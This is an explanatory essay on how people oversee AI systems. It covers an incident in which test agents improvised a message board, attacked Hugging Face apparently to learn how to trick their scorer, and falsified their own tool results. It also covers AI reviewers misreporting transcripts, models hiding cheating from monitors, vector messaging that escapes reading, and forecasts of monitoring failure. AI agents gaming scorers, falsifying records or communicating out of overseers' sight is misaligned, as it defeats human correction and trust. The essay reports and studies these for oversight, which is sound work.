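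GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reviewer because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught any.

A small random sample corrected the investigation more than any of the AI reports did. The researchers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three among the transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, and an AI agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the enlarged collection.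 If the true share had been only 95%, a sample of 100 would have produced at least 99 matches about 4% of the time.

The researchers first had the fuller record on their last visit, which gave them two days on site with it. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that their understanding changed greatly during that visit. They learned only then how the agents had divided up the work and that some had falsified parts of their own records.

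METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but the search missed at least one known case and may have missed subtler ones. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but can't rule this out. It also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or how much their elaborate coordination helped rather than distracted them.

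METR and OpenAI differ on the main motive for the attack, although both rely on the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, since many already believed that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which METR did not see before publication, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some agents probably had each motive. Outsiders cannot easily decide between the two accounts, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of the reasoning word for word. METR paraphrased others.

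OpenAI's own investigation took about five weeks, from the alert on 19 July to its report on 26 August. It covered chains of thought from millions of earlier training and test runs, so models presumably did nearly all the reading. The company found that agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and that the early notes were in plainer English than those from July. In one of the first, an agent asked others to upload a missing file.

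An internal OpenAI team observed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to test agents using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were. More readable messages would not have fixed this, because the people who read them could already tell that agents were communicating.

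The investigations also did not establish why the agents behaved as they did. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and according to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Greenblatt believes incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them. One incident can't establish a trend, but the AI reviewers struggled here even though they were about as capable as the agents they were reading about.

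### Languages that agents invent

The Hugging Face agents wrote in telegraphic English that a person with enough context could work out. Systems that learn to communicate without human examples can develop languages much further from English. In the 2010s, researchers often studied this with pairs of small neural networks that had to invent a code to solve a task together.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues gave one network an object that a second network couldn't see. Each object had one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, making 64 possible combinations. The second network had to find out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with the first. When plenty of symbols were available, the networks gave whole objects their own codes instead of naming colours and shapes. They did well on familiar objects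 but badly on new combinations. When the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed the first network's memory of earlier turns, the symbols came to stand for single properties, much as words do.

Even a code that appears to have an obvious meaning can mislead an observer. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni trained networks to tell each other which of two photographs to choose. The same networks could also communicate about images of random noise, so they must have been relying on low-level visual features. An observer would naturally have assumed that the symbols stood for things in the pictures, such as animals or tools.

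The best-known story of an invented AI language comes from a Facebook study, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which trained chatbots to divide books, hats and balls between them. Each bot valued the items differently and tried to get the most valuable share. The bots first learned from 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning. Their reward depended on the deal they got, not on the quality of their English. When both bots kept learning from each other, their sentences degenerated into repetitions such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".

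The Facebook researchers changed the bots' training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. They kept one of the two bots fixed, as a partner that still wrote like a person, and after every four rounds of reinforcement learning they trained the other for one round on the human dialogues. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The episode is good evidence that rewarding bots only for results can make them drift away from ordinary language. It does little to show that the bots were saying anything sophisticated, since repeating "to me" may have been just a crude way to bargain.

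### The readability of chains of thought

Developers now train language models in a similar way, by rewarding correct answers after the models have learned from human text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained almost entirely for correct answers wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The text became more readable, but the model did slightly worse on its tasks.

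In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote some reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave a clear answer. Harder questions produced less legible reasoning. The illegible passages seem to contribute to the answers, because accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer from only the legible parts. But when Jose sampled several chains of thought for the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to lead to a correct answer. Removing much of the odd wording may therefore reduce performance only slightly, as DeepSeek's small loss also suggests.

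A developer cares less about tidy prose than about whether a reader can tell what the model is up to. Researchers call this monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, scores it by having a monitor look for a particular behaviour:

score = share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of runs without it that the monitor clears

A monitor that is right 90% of the time in both cases scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. In 2025 the OpenAI team found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale they studied did little to reduce monitorability. The company has since reported that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability can fall even if the written reasoning stays clear, because a model that solves more of a problem without writing anything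 down gives a monitor less to go on.

METR needed the chains of thought to interpret the messages. To classify each message on the board, the investigators' software looked up the chains of thought that its writer and readers had produced at the time. If that reasoning had been less readable, the 63,000 messages would have been much harder to understand.

### Exchange without words

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through many layers of calculation, turns the last one into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token and discards the other possibilities. Choosing from 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits, although a model won't use all of that capacity.

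Models can send each other some of what they would otherwise throw away. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%. In text it would usually write "left", and the reader would never learn how close the decision was. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), Pham, Liu and colleagues had debating models send an average instead:

message = Σ p(w) × e(w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w and e(w) is the vector that represents it. The second model receives a point between "left" and "right", nearer to "left". On five sets of reasoning problems, these debates were 0.5 to 5% more accurate than debates in words.

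Other methods use vectors from deeper inside the model. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) describes pausing one model partway through its calculation and mixing in vectors from another. It reports improvements of up to 27% over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computing. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) passes on the calculations a model stores as it reads. Models store these differently, so the researchers trained a small network to translate between them. This method was roughly 3 to 5% more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast.

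A single model can also reason in vectors. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed a small model's last vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. On logic problems that required planning ahead, the model was 97% accurate with this method, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out a chain of thought. On school mathematics it was less accurate with vectors, at 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

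These experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers, so they don't show that a company would gain much by having thousands of frontier agents communicate this way. Companies may be drawn more by the savings in time and computing than by the accuracy. Greenblatt considers it lucky that the Hugging Face agents still reasoned and wrote in natural language, and thinks future systems may do nearly all their reasoning in internal vectors. Even a complete log of messages sent as vectors would be unreadable to a person.

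### Keeping messages legible

Developers can prevent or reduce this drift. Facebook's researchers stopped it by mixing in human dialogues, and DeepSeek reduced it with a simple reward. Developers can also avoid connecting models by vectors, though this lowers accuracy by a few points.

Developers have to be careful about what they reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for thoughts about cheating could keep cheating without mentioning it. According to METR, OpenAI therefore tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Rewarding a model for writing in English seems safer than rewarding it for text that scores well with a monitor, though any pressure on the text could make it less candid.

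Messages between agents are easier to control than private reasoning, because the developer can design the channel they pass through. The developer could require each agent to state in full sentences what it has done and what it is asking for. A separate model could then rewrite each message in plain English before delivering it, so that agents could not come to depend on private abbreviations. If messages did make up only about 0.1% of the output in the Navier–Stokes run, rewriting them all would have added little computation. Rewriting would lose some meaning, and the agents might need to send more messages to make up for it.

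Such rules apply only to the channel that the developer provides. OpenAI had an official tool for collaboration between agents, but the Hugging Face agents improvised their own. OpenAI believes they did so because training with the official tool had taught them that working with other agents is useful. In one of the training runs behind the unreleased model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Developers therefore have to close off other channels as well as design a readable one.

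When models exchange vectors, researchers may still be able to read some of them. The simplest method, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes a vector from the middle of the model's calculation, treats it as if it were the last one and lists the tokens that the model would then favour. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a second model to answer questions about the first one's vectors in ordinary language. The researchers used this method to recover instructions that the first model had received. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues also reported partly decoding a model's internals.

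Partial decoding is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a decoder reports that two agents are discussing stolen passwords, someone can look for the passwords. If it reports nothing unusual, the agents may still be discussing something it can't detect. Decoders that answer in sentences are also a form of delegated review, and their answers may be fluent but wrong. Researchers can test these decoders on vectors that come from text they already know, but they have no known meanings to check against when two models have developed a code between themselves. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks show how easily an observer can give such a code a plausible but incorrect interpretation.

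## Surveys, forecasts and legal requirements

People can be confident that they have understood an AI system's work and still be wrong. Surveys measure that confidence, which is much easier than measuring how many errors people catch. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) asked students and staff at a German institute whether they could verify AI's answers. Of the 22 who replied, 19 (86.4%) felt able to do so for simple problems, 15 (68.2%) for difficult ones and 13 (59.1%) for complex ones. The respondents weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the share of the wider group who felt able to verify answers to complex problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

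*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compares this survey with the two before it, all three conducted over six months. The share of respondents who felt able to check simple answers fell from 100% to 94.3% and then to 86.4%. For complex answers, the share rose from 65.0% to 72.7% and then fell to 59.1%. Daily use of AI nearly doubled over the same period, and the researchers suggest that people may be relying on AI faster than they learn to check it. But the group changed between surveys, and the number of people who felt able to check complex answers was 13 in both the first and the last.

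Participants also tried four mathematics problems and could consult ChatGPT. In the hardest, a factory can make 100 units in total. Product A earns 50 a unit and product B earns 30, and the factory can make at most 20 more units of B than of A. The best plan is to make only A, which earns 5,000, but only 11 of 23 participants got it right. Many chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. They could have caught the mistake by replacing one unit of B with one of A and seeing the profit rise.

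On that problem, 93.8% of those who consulted ChatGPT believed its answer was right, while 80.0% of respondents said they could prove it. The gap was widest on a probability problem, where the figures were 88.2% and 71.4%. Huemmer and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to believe an answer than to be able to prove it, but the two percentages seem to describe different groups. On the easiest problem, 90.9% said they could prove the answer, though only one person had consulted ChatGPT. The figures for proof must therefore include people who hadn't used ChatGPT, which may explain part of the gap.

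Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people could verify anything. They suggest giving participants AI answers that contain deliberate errors. The EduPanel experiment did this, and its experts caught 44% of the errors. A survey can't replace such a test because participants can't report errors they didn't notice.

### What developers and managers report

Surveys are better at showing what people do and what they find difficult. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 30,903 developers in 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. Stack Overflow's chief executive calls developers' scepticism "a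 critical safeguard" in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-review tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 48% always check it before committing it. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* overstates this in its headline as nearly half of developers not checking, since someone who doesn't always check may still check most of the time.

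Many developers say review has become more work. In Sonar's survey, 38% found AI-written code harder to review than a colleague's, and 61% said AI often writes code that looks right but isn't reliable. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers later in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 58% needed more time to review AI's output, although 76% of regular users said they wrote code faster. Review may take longer because each change is harder to review or because there are more changes. The survey also found that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years.

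The survey results don't show whether trust is rising or falling. In 2025, 33% of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted the accuracy of AI's output, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). The 2026 figure of nearly half comes from a different question, about work that the developer can verify, so it doesn't show a recovery. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take the survey and that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels.

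*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers write about code review outside surveys. Its "opinions" are 1,263 web articles and 1,837 Reddit threads, and a language model did the first sorting of their content. Some writers see review as the new bottleneck, others think people can stop doing it, and a third group fears that developers who no longer review code will stop understanding their own systems. The researchers combined these views into a theory with 67 cause-and-effect relationships. Its main claim is that whether software gets better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review, rather than on AI itself.

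They offer this as a theory for others to test, because the documents show only what people argue, and AI may have written some of them. They began the project because they could get no further with data from GitHub. The share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, whereas the share without human review rose at the company that He and colleagues studied. But 40.1% of the agent-written changes were reviewed only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code had a higher rate of independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate otherwise.

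Managers also value human review, at least in principle. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work. A random half read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and the rest read about tasks that need judgement, such as complex customer enquiries. Both groups rated how important it would be for a person to critically review AI's results. The average was 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for complex ones. The difference is small partly because the ratings for standardised tasks were already close to the maximum.

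Managers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from the description of the task. The managers rated the importance of review but did not say whether their staff could do it or how many hours they would pay for. More managers expected AI to reduce the hiring of experienced people (24.9%) than to increase it (10.1%), although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more of them, partly to oversee AI. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected a reduction, so firms may also train fewer future experienced reviewers.

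### Forecasts that people will lose track

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, called it strikingly plausible that AI models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected that by the end of that process, people would understand what the systems were doing only as far as the systems explained it to them, as an adult might to a child.

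Aschenbrenner was nevertheless optimistic about controlling such systems. He thought scalable oversight could work for models somewhat more capable than people, and that those models could then do the research needed to supervise their successors. His plan therefore depends on people judging AI-run safety research well when it is becoming hard to follow, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors at that stage.

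*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors (2025), tells a similar story month by month about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 its models begin to reason in vectors instead of words, using an idea like the one Hao and colleagues tested on a small model. By June, most of the company's staff can no longer contribute usefully, and the best researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. By September, 300,000 copies of a newer model are working at about 50 times human speed. The company relies on the previous model to monitor them, but their reasoning is as hard for that model to understand as that model's reasoning is for people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors regarded 2027 as about the most likely year for these events, though their median estimates were later.

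### Control without understanding

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new capability has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation and the money companies lose on unreliable systems.

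Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI through audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system is permitted to do. They expect this to make up a growing share of human work. They agree that having a person approve every output would be impractical, but they don't think control requires it.

The trials of AI-run shops suggest that people can sometimes block an AI's bad decision without understanding its reasoning. An Andon Labs employee didn't need to know why an agent had agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 to refuse to buy them. But somebody had to approve each purchase, and an ordinary person knows what a MacBook costs. An AI company that lets thousands of agents design its next model has no equally familiar standard for checking their work. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* argue that, for this reason, people who can't follow the research eventually have to trust the systems doing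 it.

The two sides also disagree about how companies behave under pressure. In *AI 2027*, fear of a Chinese rival leads OpenBrain to keep using a model that its safety team distrusts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish companies that deploy systems they can't control. That is plausible when customers suffer the failure and can see it, but less so for an AI company's internal research, where regulators and customers may learn of a problem months later.

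They disagree about speed partly because they are describing different parts of the economy. IT之家 reports that 96% of the working developers JetBrains surveyed use at least one AI tool at work, so adoption in software has been fast. The German firms in the experiment by Rost and Stephany used an average of 2.2 of six kinds of AI application, and most managers expected no effect on hiring within two years. Slow adoption among German manufacturers would not slow research inside an AI company.

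In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that transparency and auditing are useful. They also agreed that a sufficiently capable AI, if companies deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such a system is close.

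### Predictions and events

Most of the events in *AI 2027* are not yet due, but some evidence already bears on the forecasts.

| Forecast | Prediction | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI can plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Agents did the engineering for two research papers, but the original authors rejected both |
| *AI 2027* | AI assistance speeds up a leading company's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026 | No independent measurement; AI use raised pull requests about 1.46-fold at one software company |
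| *AI 2027* | Agents reason in unreadable vectors from March 2027 | The Hugging Face agents still reasoned in English |
| *AI 2027* | An AI monitor can't follow the newer model by September 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes when reading other agents' transcripts in August 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | An AI system raised charity donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers |

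Delegated monitoring ran into trouble about a year earlier than in *AI 2027*, but for different reasons. METR's AI reviewers could follow the transcripts but misreported some of them, so the failure was less complete than the one in the story. On research ability, Anthropic's own models judged that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research by August 2026, which points towards Aschenbrenner's forecast more than the two rejected papers do. (Kapoor helped to run the study of those papers.)

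The donation experiment is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and people may have been glad to make it. Their larger claim, that the transformation will take decades, has no date by which it could be proved wrong, so two years of fast progress can't refute it. *AI 2027* is easier to refute because it names months.

### Embedded evaluators

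Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2016 paper that named the problem of scalable oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He also called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, which it could do alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

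METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests what such evaluators would need. With permanent access to complete logs, they could choose their own samples instead of starting from transcripts the company had selected, and they wouldn't have to reconstruct events weeks later. But if they had to accept the limits that OpenAI placed on METR's questions and quotations, they might find a problem and be unable to explain it to the public.

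Evaluators could not read every transcript. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 50 transcripts a week reach a person, and two evaluators could read all of those at an hour each. The transcripts that the monitors clear are harder to check. If one in 100,000 of them contained serious misconduct, evaluators would have to read about 300,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding a case, which would take one person 150 years of full-time work at an hour each.

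Testing the monitor would take much less time. Evaluators could plant 100 transcripts of known misconduct and count how many the monitor flags. If it flagged 95, its detection rate for that kind of misconduct would probably be between 89% and 98%.

Evaluators could also review how staff responded to warnings, which usually takes no special knowledge of the model. In June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test whose agents were messaging one another. An outsider could have read the exchange in minutes and questioned the decision two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether staff would have acted on the objection depends on the evaluators' authority, since a right to inspect a test does not by itself include a right to stop it.

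### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some overseers that authority. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or act as safety components in electricity supply. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

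- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

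These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Little of the work that people now find hardest to review would count as high-risk. An agent like Luna probably would in Europe because it hires staff, but it would not if it only set prices. Ordinary AI-written code and mathematical proofs fall outside Article 14, and the Act exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research.

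### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 rely on abilities people don't have. He compared 41 policies, including an early draft of the AI Act, with research on how people use algorithms. In that research, people often deferred to bad advice and overrode good advice. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and telling officials to watch for automation bias doesn't enable them to resist it.

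Green's second criticism is that such rules can do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person, who may have had two minutes per case, takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

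Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that individual overseers are unreliable and that the EU AI Act gives little guidance on making them effective. But democracies already assume that officials may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and they respond with fixed terms, collective decisions, published reasons and appeals. Laux would apply the same principles to people who oversee AI, so that the system doesn't depend on any one of them being right.

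This answers Green's objection to relying on a lone reviewer, but the members of a committee can share a blind spot. Laux also comes close to Green's own remedy, since both would have institutions check the overseers. Article 14 leaves room for such checks by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could ask a maker to plant errors in the system's output and report how many of those errors trained overseers caught, and could reject the system if they missed most of them.

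Article 14's requirement for a stop button is easier to defend, because stopping a system takes less skill than judging its work. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic tool after a run of strange results without knowing what caused them. But someone still has to recognise that the results are strange enough to justify switching it off.
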